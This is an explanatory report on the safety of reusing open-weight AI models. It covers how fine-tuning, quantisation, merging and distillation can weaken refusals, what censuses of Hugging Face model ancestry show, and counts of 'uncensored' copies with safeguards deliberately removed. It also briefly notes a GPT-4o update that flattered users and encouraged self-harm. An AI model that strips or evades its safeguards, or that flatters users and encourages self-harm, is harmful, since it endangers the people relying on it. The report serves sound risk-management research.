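# The safety of reusing and combining AI models across organisations

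## What it means to reuse, modify and combine AI models

An AI model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers, together with a program that runs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of making a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many organisations that build with AI therefore start from a model that somebody else trained. They train it further on their own documents, shrink it to run on a cheaper machine, blend it with other models, or copy its behaviour into a smaller one. Some never hold the file and only send the model questions over the internet.

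The organisation that trained a model (the upstream developer) usually tests it, trains it to decline harmful requests and documents its intended use. Reuse creates a safety problem of its own because an organisation that later changes the model may undo some of this work without noticing, and the next organisation to use it may not know that anything changed.

### Weights and access

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model is a network of simple computing units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly the output of one unit counts in the next. Training starts from more or less random weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. The trained weights determine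 what the model can do and which requests it refuses. They aren't labelled by topic, so nobody can look through the file for what the model has learned about explosives, for example, and people mostly change a model by training it more.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send in text and get text back. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights, usually on a model hub (a website for publishing models, such as Hugging Face), so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot reach to releases that include the training data and code with no limits on use. They caution against calling every open-weight model open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance,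 come without their training code and under a restrictive licence.

A company can replace a faulty model that it hosts, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hub can remove a model from its pages, which stops casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people already have.

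If a developer can withdraw a model, the people who depend on it can lose access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and it restored access only on 1 July. The government lifted its order after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A developer can add safeguards in this way to a model it hosts, but if it has published the weights, it can only offer a new version and hope that people switch.

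### The kinds of reuse

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A downstream developer, meaning one that modifies someone else's model or builds it into a product, collects examples of the behaviour it wants and uses them to adjust the model's weights, by the same procedure as in the original training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a developer can do this without knowing how the original model was built, and that the original's builder need not know what the fine-tuning is for. This was seldom the case with older, single-purpose AI. A bank that wanted a new kind of credit score, for example, usually had to build a new model, and whoever built it knew what it was for. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through an API, where the customer uploads examples and the company trains and hosts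 the modified model.

An adapter has much the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model but takes far less computing. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small set of added weights, often less than a hundredth of the model's size. Publishers can share the adapter as its own file, and users download the base model (the one it modifies) separately. Users can swap or stack adapters on the same base model, so they may run a combination that none of the publishers has seen.

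Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. Developers commonly keep each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. A typical method splits the weights into small groups, records the range of each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few levels within that range. With 4 bits per weight, there are sixteen levels, and the file shrinks to roughly 35 gigabytes. This takes little or no new training. But the rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, and how much that matters depends on what the model is used for.

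Merging combines the weights of several models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. The models normally need the same internal layout, and merging works best when they were all adapted from the same base model. It usually needs no training data, and someone who knows nothing about how the original models were made can do it in an afternoon.

In distillation, the reuser trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The reuser sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. This requires only API access to the teacher, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and other organisations can also distil models they do not own.

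Several organisations can also train one model together without pooling their data. In a common arrangement, a coordinator sends the current weights to every participant, and each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator then averages these changes to produce the next version. The standard example is a group of hospitals that are not allowed to share patient files.

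The last possibility is to use several unmodified models on one task. A program might have one company's model write a plan, another's write the code and a third's check it. Sometimes an AI agent, rather than a person, chooses the models. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can recruit other AIs as assistants, some of which may be untrustworthy.

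| Kind of reuse | What the reuser needs | What the upstream developer can see | Whether it can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on downloaded weights | Weights, examples, computing power | Nothing, unless the reuser publishes the result | No |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Access and examples | The examples and all later requests | Yes |
| Adapter on downloaded weights | Weights, examples, modest hardware | Nothing, unless the reuser publishes the adapter | No |
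| Quantisation | Weights | Nothing, unless the reuser publishes the result | No |
| Merging | The weights of every model in the merge | Nothing, unless the reuser publishes the result | No |
| Distillation | Outputs | The requests, if it hosts the teacher | It can cut off a hosted teacher, never the student |
| Joint training | A copy of the shared model and a link to the coordinator | As coordinator, the changes that participants send (some schemes encrypt even these) | It can stop the training, but participants keep their copies |
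| Calling several models | Access to each model, or its weights | As host, only the requests to its own model | Yes, if it hosts the model |

Once people have downloaded the weights, the upstream developer has few ways to learn how they use them. It can look through the derived models that others choose to publish, or hide an identifying pattern in the weights before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such patterns are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models behind an API. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it gives the developer no way to detect violations.

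### What people gain from it

The obvious benefit of reusing a model is lower cost. A clinic or small company that could never afford to train a model can adapt an existing one for tasks such as writing medical notes or drafting legal documents. Large developers have little commercial reason to serve languages with few speakers, but speakers of those languages can fine-tune open-weight models themselves. Users who run a model on their own machines also keep their data there, which matters to hospitals and law firms, and they can use the model without an internet connection.

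Published weights let researchers outside the big companies do work that API access cannot fully support. Much research on how models function internally requires the weights, as do realistic tests of what an attacker could do with a published model. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims and that defenders can adapt a model to find flaws in their own software. They concede that reproducing the full training process also requires the training data and code.

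Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk of openly releasing models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. For the most capable models, much depends on what happens to the safeguards.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Developers build some safeguards into the weights. In safety training, a developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it refuses similar requests. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed data on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version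 trained with the data. The reduction was modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor.

Other safeguards operate outside a hosted model and don't change its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic runs Fable with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers it. Approved customers get Mythos, which has some of these classifiers turned off. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the verification programmes through which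 organisations apply for Mythos. The filters change from version to version. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a company builds on a hosted model, its tests may therefore go out of date even though it has changed nothing.

A downloaded model file includes none of these outer safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and many reusers will welcome it, but Casper and colleagues observe that it is trivial to switch off. The developer cannot check accounts or monitor use when the model runs on someone else's computer.

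Safety training is stored in a model's weights and copied with them, but later changes can weaken it. Fine-tuning can unintentionally erode a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Training an adapter, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing, carries the same risk. Fine-tuning through an API leaves the host's filters in place, but it can also override the model's trained refusals. The effects of quantisation and merging are harder to predict, since neither requires new examples. Tse and colleagues list both, along with distillation, pruning and several other changes, as modifications that current safeguards typically fail to withstand. However, they consider a determined attacker and give no separate failure rate for each change, so their claim does not show how often an ordinary merge or routine 4-bit quantisation removes a model's refusals.

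In distillation, the student gets no filter from the teacher, and it learns to refuse only if refusals are among the answers it trains on. A reuser might naturally discard refusals as useless examples, but the student then won't learn to refuse. In joint training, the shared model gets whatever safety training the participants agree on, and it has a filter only if someone hosts the finished model and installs one.

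Calling several hosted models leaves both kinds of safeguard in place. But each company's filter checks only the part of the task sent to that company, so the filters may miss a harmful request that has been split into harmless-looking parts.

### One model in four hands

Suppose a company called Northgate trains a model, Heron, and publishes the weights. Northgate knows what went into the training data, which requests it trained Heron to refuse, and how Heron performed in its tests, most of which were in English. It does not know who downloads Heron or why.

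A hospital in Tallinn fine-tunes Heron on Estonian clinical notes and publishes the result, Heron-Med, for other hospitals. It knows its notes and has checked that Heron-Med's summaries are good enough for doctors, who will read them critically. It has never seen Northgate's safety data and did not think to ask whether Heron-Med still refuses the requests that Heron refused. It controls only its own page on the hub.

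An enthusiast merges Heron-Med with another descendant of Heron that somebody had tuned to give short, confident answers. The merged model, Heron-Mix, does well on a public medical quiz, and the enthusiast posts the score. The enthusiast has neither parent's training data and cannot read Estonian.

Then a small firm downloads Heron-Mix, quantises it to run on a phone and builds an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The firm knows its customers better than anyone upstream does, but it doesn't know that the hospital meant the model for doctors. It writes the app's standing instructions and can add a filter or withdraw the app.

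One evening a patient asks, in Estonian, whether she may double her dose. The app answers yes, briefly and with confidence.

Everyone had tested something. Northgate tested refusals, but only in English and before anyone changed the weights. The hospital tested Estonian, but for use by doctors. The quiz tested knowledge rather than caution, and the firm tried fifty typical questions. The fault could lie in the fine-tuning, the merge or the rounding, or in giving a patient a tool made for doctors. Finding out would require putting the same question to all four versions, which is possible here only because the earlier files happen to be public. If Northgate is at fault and publishes a corrected Heron, the patient is no safer until the hospital, the enthusiast and the firm have each redone their own part.

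Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop, describes similar roles: model provider, adapter, hosting service and application developer. But it stresses that the steps in the chain may repeat, run in parallel or not happen at all, and that one company often fills several roles. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in such a chain fully understands how the system works. Suppliers keep some of what they know confidential for commercial reasons, and some risks come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use.

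It is not enough for each organisation to test its own contribution and pass on the results. Wang and colleagues doubt that results for a base model carry over so easily, because later fine-tuning and prompting can change its behaviour a great deal, and because tests of a model on its own miss harms that depend on where and how people use it. Tse and colleagues want upstream developers to fine-tune their own models for harm before release and see how harmful they become. Such a test gives some idea of the worst behaviour an attacker could get out of Heron, but it could hardly have predicted how Heron-Mix would behave, since neither of the two models that were merged to make it existed yet.

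Still, tests of the parts are probably useful, and testing every derived model from scratch would cancel much of the saving from reuse. We need to know for which kinds of reuse, and which kinds of behaviour, testing each part is enough to judge the whole. This may well differ between a merge, which changes the weights, and a team of hosted models, which changes only the input each model receives. It may also differ between a model's knowledge and its refusals.

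## Counts of public models and their ancestry

In the case of Heron, Northgate could warn the makers of the medicines app only if it knew that their model descended from its own. For real models, the obvious place to look for ancestry is Hugging Face, the largest hub. Most models there have a model card, a description by the publisher with standard fields for the licence, languages, task and base model. Several research teams have downloaded these fields for every public model on the site and linked each model to its declared parents. Their counts are probably the best evidence of how much public reuse there is, but they are only as accurate as the publishers' declarations, because the teams did not compare the models' weights.

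### How many models derive from others

In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,817,398 public models on 25 June 2025, of which 540,838 had a declared parent. Models with a declared parent, together with those parents, made up 31% of all models and received 88% of all downloads.

The 88% doesn't mean that people mostly download derived models. Models that others had built on took 82% of downloads, and derived models took only 15%. (Some models are both, so the two figures overlap.)

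Hugging Face lets a publisher label a relation as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantisation or a merge. Chen and colleagues treat adapters as a form of fine-tuning, and on that basis fine-tuning produced 79% of the derived models, quantisation 19% and merging 2%. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data, collected on 3 February 2026, when the hub had 2,556,240 models. It found a valid derivation record for 750,495 of them (29%), and its figures work out to the same three percentages. It also counted adapters separately, and they were the most common kind of derived model, at 270,177 against 243,502 other fine-tuned models.

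The hub has kept growing since then, and Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in the autumn of 2026. But 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the company's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The number of derived models is therefore a poor guide to how many people a faulty model could reach.

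Counts for a single family also depend on who counts them. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular base on the hub. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put their derivatives at 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. By 1 December the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. The Russian-language report *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) notes that Hugging Face counts only activity on its own site, while Alibaba also distributes models through its own hub, ModelScope, which is one likely reason for the difference. If Alibaba's number is right, about half of Qwen's public descendants were missing from the records all these censuses use.

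Counts of parent–child links drawn from Hugging Face's own data also disagree. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million links in a July 2025 snapshot, more than five times as many as Chen and colleagues found a few weeks earlier among almost as many models. The two presumably define a link differently. Chen and colleagues report exactly as many links as derived models, which must be too few because a merged model has several parents, but merges are far too rare to explain a fivefold gap. The proportions of fine-tuning, quantisation and merging seem more reliable than any total, since two teams found the same proportions seven months apart.

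### Chains and families

A derived model can itself become the base for other models. Chen and colleagues traced every path from an original model to a model with no descendants and found 1,008,871 such chains. The average chain length was six, and about 6% of chains were longer than fifteen steps.

The average of six steps is taken over chains, not models, so the typical model is not necessarily six steps from its origin. Merging increases the number of chains, since a model merged from two parents, each merged from two others, is at the end of at least four. This is probably why merging is the most frequent step in 48.5% of chains although it produced only 2% of derived models. In the extreme case, the publisher of one small text model, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, declares 65 parents for it and is unlikely to have seen safety tests for all of them.

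The longest chain runs 40 steps from Command R, a language model from the Canadian company Cohere, to a model called command-r-1-layer. Judging by the names, somebody probably removed the original's layers one at a time and published each result. If so, the chain's length does not reflect reuse across 40 organisations. Chen and colleagues list every step as fine-tuning because the hub has no label for removing layers.

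Most derived models are in fact dead ends. Wei and colleagues found only 29,286 models that had both a parent and a child, about 4% of the models in their network. They also measured whether such a model takes over from its parent. For the 90 days after its release, they counted the new models that derived from it alone (X), from its parent alone (Z) and from both (Y), and computed

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

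The score is −1 if everyone keeps using the parent model and 1 if everyone switches to the newer one. The average was −0.53, so developers mostly build on the original model rather than on each other's modifications.

The result is a few very large families and many tiny ones. Chen and colleagues found 25,184 original models with descendants. Four fifths of these families had five members or fewer, but the ten largest together contained 31% of all models with a declared relation. The largest, descended from the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, had 32,554 members. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a family of more ordinary size, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1. That model had eighteen direct children, thirteen of them quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, and the whole tree contained 147 models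 over five generations.

This concentration mostly helps upstream developers. Careful testing of a few dozen base models would cover the starting point of a large share of public reuse, though not the changes people made afterwards.

Publishers also delete base models. In weekly snapshots over 17 weeks from March to July 2025, Chen and colleagues found that publishers added an average of 27,311 models a week and deleted 6,190. Only 127 of the deleted models were bases for others, but their removal left 528 dependent models a week without a traceable origin, a small number compared with the 7,432 derived models that appeared each week. An adapter cannot run without its base model, so its users need to have kept a copy. A merged or fully fine-tuned model still works, but nobody can test the missing parent to trace a fault.

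Other base models change while people are using them. In the same 17 weeks, about 8% of models received an update that looked substantive from its description. Hugging Face has a field for publishers to link to a newer version of a model, but it had been filled in for only 1,899 models, or 0.1% of the hub. Downstream developers generally have to check for themselves whether a base model has been superseded.

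### Whose models people download

Download figures need some cleaning before we can learn much about people from them. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

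Even then, download counts greatly overstated the popularity of old models, because software fetches them automatically. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads the same small, outdated model whenever its automated tests run. For much of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old. Chen and colleagues describe no such filter, so some of the 82% of downloads they credit to base models may be automated fetches of files that nobody then uses.

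In the corrected data, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no known affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. They convert models into formats that run well on particular software or hardware, and often quantise them in the process. Many people therefore get a model from someone who did not train it and may not have tested it.

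Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to look up how 2,875 of the most downloaded models had been made. These models account for about half of all downloads. The share of downloads going to quantised models rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. The share for adapters and similar lightweight forms of fine-tuning rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, while the share for merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. The annotation makes these figures more trustworthy than the hub's own labels, but they cover only popular models.

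Country figures also vary with the method. Longpre and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gives Chinese models 41% of the past year's downloads. The two cover different periods and perhaps treat derived models differently. Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of a repackaged version of Alibaba's Qwen to the repackager. Measuring how many people depend on Alibaba's training choices would mean crediting those downloads to Alibaba, which requires a record of the parent model.

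A model may come from a different country than its publisher. According to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer data, most open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were modified or converted versions of Chinese models.

### Licences and documentation

A model card can name the model's parent and describe what the developer permits, what data went into the model and what it is bad at. Laufer and colleagues compared the cards and tags of parents and children across 1.86 million models to see how much of this information is carried over.

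Licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. The twenty most common licences can be ordered so that 84% of the changes run down the list, with restrictive licences from companies such as Google and Meta near the top and permissive ones, which allow nearly any use, further down. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms, which forbid certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. When the licence label changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has any such restriction.

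A new label doesn't cancel the original terms, but someone who sees only the derived model may never learn of them. A use restriction that the upstream developer meant as a safeguard then has no effect on people who would have respected it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but the data do not distinguish this explanation from carelessness.

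On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a close variant. The phrase appears on cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or quantised copies, so it probably comes from fine-tuning software. The list of supported languages also shrinks, usually towards English alone. A shorter list can reflect real specialisation, and a short card on a quantised copy may be fine if it links to a good one.

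The gaps affect popular models too. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 378 from the 24,686 text-generation models in the top tenth by downloads. Of these, 83% listed no performance figures and 28% listed no licence. Among those for which training data was relevant, 77% did not identify any. Of 41 models labelled as fine-tunes, only 11 referred to the dataset. The audit did not check whether model cards report safety tests, so it does not show how often those results reach the next user. Upstream disclosure is also falling. In Longpre and colleagues' figures, models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025.

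### The missing parents

The same audit of 378 models also checked the records that every census depends on. Two researchers read the official documentation for each model, including developers' websites and code repositories, and independently decided whether the declared parent was correct and whether there was an undeclared one. A third settled their few disagreements.

| What the publisher declared | What the reviewers found | Models |
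|---|---|---|
| A parent | The declared relation is correct | 172 |
| A parent | The declared relation is wrong | 5 |
| No parent | The model derives from another | 79 |
| No parent | No sign that it derives from another | 122 |

Precision, the share of declared relations that are correct, is 97% (172 of 177). Recall, the share of derived models for which the records contain a correct relation, is 69% (172 of 251).

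Precision matters to somebody who finds a model whose card says it comes from Heron, and they should usually believe the card. Northgate, which has found a flaw in Heron and wants to warn everyone who built on it, depends on recall. If Heron has 1,000 descendants and the audit's rates apply to them, a search of the hub would return about 705 models, of which about 20 would not be descendants, and would miss 315 that are.

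Of the 201 models with no declared parent, 79 (39%) did have one, so a blank field does not reliably show that the publisher trained the model from scratch.

Errors also build up along a chain. If each publisher had an independent 68.5% chance of declaring the parent, the full ancestry of a model three steps from its origin would be on record about a third of the time (0.685³ ≈ 0.32). In practice the chances are not independent, because some communities fill in the field diligently and others never do, so complete and empty records probably cluster. Either way, the censuses probably underestimate the length of chains and the size of families.

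Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Google did not link one of its own Gemma models to the base model it was fine-tuned from. Other publishers had converted a model to another file format, which the hub has no label for. One group that converted a Qwen model this way named the correct parent but labelled the result a fine-tune, which Chen and colleagues count as an error.

Sampling alone gives the 69% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The figure is also probably too high, because the reviewers could find an undeclared parent only if some document mentioned it or they recognised the model. They would have recorded a thoroughly disguised copy as an original. The audit covered only popular text models, so how well publishers document the other nine tenths, or models for images and speech, is unknown.

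### Ways to recover or record ancestry

If publishers don't declare a model's parent, it may be possible to identify it from the model's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights tend to be much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model with the same layout. Comparing two weight files can therefore show that the models are related, though it doesn't automatically show which came first. Laufer and colleagues cite one clue to the order from earlier work by Sclocchi and colleagues, who found that models higher up a family tree tend to have larger weights overall.

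Another approach is to compare how models behave. Wei and colleagues describe a method called LLM DNA, which represents each model by its behaviour and looks for undocumented relatives among models with similar representations. In another method, researchers disturb a model slightly, measure how its gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the weights) respond, and treat the pattern as a fingerprint of the model's family. Wei and colleagues give no error rates for either method, so their account doesn't show how many of the missing parents such methods would find, or how many false ones they would add. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that one model inherited another's weights, because a student distilled from a teacher may answer much as the teacher does without having inherited any of them.

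There is better evidence for a more modest repair, predicting missing metadata fields. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) test this in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. Their method relies on the configuration file that comes with most language models, which lists the settings that software needs to load the weights. People who modify a model tend to change this list in predictable ways. For example, they drop general settings for text generation and add ones specific to a task or to quantisation. Ajibode and colleagues used a dataset of 317,133 language models to train classifiers that predict missing fields from the names of these settings and the tags on the model's page. The classifiers identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task 91.3% of the time.

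They then filled in missing licences and reuse methods for 167,089 models. The number of chains in which every step had a known method rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and the results showed that fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported. This makes the existing family trees much more informative but adds no missing parents, because the program can infer how one model was made from another only if the link between them is already recorded. Its accuracy can also be measured only on models whose publishers stated the reuse method, and these may differ from the rest.

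Licences pose a special difficulty, because a licence is something the rights-holder grants. A program can predict which one a publisher would probably have chosen, and this may help to flag a conflict, but nobody can rely on the prediction as permission. With the gaps filled in, Ajibode and colleagues found an incompatibility in 36.8% of licence patterns along the chains, up from 34.8%. The most common was a step from non-commercial to commercial terms. (A pattern here is a sequence of licences, so the figure is not comparable with the 15% of parent–child pairs whose licences differ.)

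The alternative is to create reliable records at the start. A publisher can sign a model file by computing a short digital fingerprint of it and encrypting the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose a tampered copy of Heron. But a fine-tuned or quantised version has a different fingerprint, so Northgate's signature doesn't match it. The hospital would have to sign Heron-Med itself and include Heron's fingerprint in the signed record, then the enthusiast would have to do the same for Heron-Mix, and so on. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a publisher can sign a dangerous model too.

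Chen and colleagues recommend that developers sign each version, and that Hugging Face require a fingerprint of the base model whenever someone uploads a derived one. They did not test either measure. Their evidence is interviews with two industry developers and one academic, who thought that signing and better records would improve traceability but worried about the cost.

The same interviews covered bills of materials. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of every component in a program, with versions and licences. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, companies can use the list to check whether their software contains it. An AI version would list the base models, datasets, licences and test results behind a model. It could also record steps such as distillation, which the hub currently has no label for.

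Someone has to fill in the bill of materials for an AI model. For ordinary software, tools can usually generate the list because a program must name its components to load them, but a merged or fully fine-tuned model runs without any mention of its parents. Ajibode and colleagues think that bills of materials for AI will remain theoretical until there is a reliable way to recover the missing information, and they see their own classifiers as a step towards generating the lists automatically. Hugging Face's base-model field is already a one-line bill of materials, but even among the most popular text models, voluntary declaration missed nearly a third of the derived ones. A longer voluntary form would probably do no better. A hub could refuse uploads with an empty field, which should catch publishers who forget to fill it in, but a publisher who wants to hide a model's ancestry could still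 enter a false answer or use another site.

For now, a developer who finds a flaw in a base model can identify most of the popular text models that descend from it, but has no dependable way to find the rest.

### Use, distillation and harm

Even a perfect family tree of the hub would leave out most of what people do with models. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that a download is a request for certain files. An automated test may make thousands of these requests without anyone using the model, and a company may download a model once, fine-tune it privately and serve it to millions of customers. According to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, Hugging Face acknowledges that its statistics exclude private deployments and API use.

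The hub hosts small public applications, called Spaces, that run models for visitors. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models, or 2.24%, had a link to at least one Space. The other models may still be in use, since most commercial products would never appear on the hub and many Spaces have no recorded link to the model they run. The hub can therefore seldom show what anyone uses a derived model for, and it would normally have no record of a medicines app that used one.

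Distillation is nearly invisible in these records. A conscientious publisher who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a hosted model's answers will declare the open-weight model, but the records have no separate field for the hosted model, which acted as the teacher. Longpre and colleagues report that distillation has not become more popular among the models they annotated, but annotators can only record what publishers disclose, and someone who copied a competitor's model against its terms has good reason not to disclose it.

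Ancestry also does not show that a model is harmful. If a model descends from a flawed parent, that is a reason to test it, since the flaw may have been passed on, weakened or made worse. Chen and colleagues tested a small number of parent–child pairs and found that the outcome varied with the kind of modification. Some publishers advertise in a model's name that they have removed its refusals, so these copies can be counted. Fine-tunes that have lost their refusals by accident can't be counted this way, because they look like any other fine-tune on the hub.

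## Counts of public copies with the safeguards removed

People who deliberately remove a model's refusals usually label the result "uncensored" in its name or model card so that others can find it. The most recent large count of such models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company looked for such models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

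### Finding and sorting the models

The company searched with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known for such models. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories (pages on the hub that each hold the files of a model or dataset). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false positives, which left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. An original here is a model whose refusals the publisher removed. A repackaged copy is an uncensored model converted, usually by quantising it, into a format that runs well on ordinary computers.

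GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The study therefore has no figures for precision or recall, and its totals could be too high or too low. The keyword search also misses any model whose publisher does not advertise the removal of its safeguards.

Two earlier counts gave similar totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 up to July 2025. But the three counts cover different things. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also picks up models made for games and fiction. Lin and colleagues included base models that never had any safety training. One of these, from the French company Mistral, is the most popular model on their list, with 20 million downloads.

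The number of public copies with the safeguards removed is clearly growing. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month up to October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, following the release of a tool that automates the removal. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of models labelled with the name of one removal method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

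### Who makes the copies

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that removed refusals from models and 1,011 that repackaged the results. These were mostly different accounts, as only 24% of those that removed refusals also did any repackaging. Most of the accounts that removed refusals (61%) had published a single model.

Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest published 2,905, using a partly automated process and a public page where anyone can request a conversion. The third largest describes itself as part of the same team, so the three accounts may be only two operations. It had converted more than 26,000 models in total, of which only 364 were copies of uncensored ones. A repackager therefore needs no particular interest in removing safeguards. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and repackagers coordinate.

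Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but the copies were very unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals averaged fewer than two. The overall average also doesn't show how many originals had no copies, and those would be the easiest to remove.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned one of the models in the study, an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. It reportedly refused only 2.2% of requests. Other accounts, including two of the three largest repackagers, then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face in four formats. Many people who run models on their own computers use Ollama instead of Hugging Face. Ollama is a program with its own registry of models, where other models from the same family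 are available by default.

If Venice.ai deleted its page, the 73 copies would stay up because they belong to other accounts. Hugging Face could delete them, but it would have to find them first, and a quantised copy does not have the same digital fingerprint as the original file. It has no control over Ollama or other hubs. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs and found a third of their uncensored models (3,826) on at least one of them. Most were on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope.

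People also keep copies on their own disks, outside the hubs. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw these copies. Their owners can upload the files again under another name.

Repackaging an uncensored model does not seem to restore its refusals. Lin and colleagues tested a small sample of compressed uncensored models, which answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

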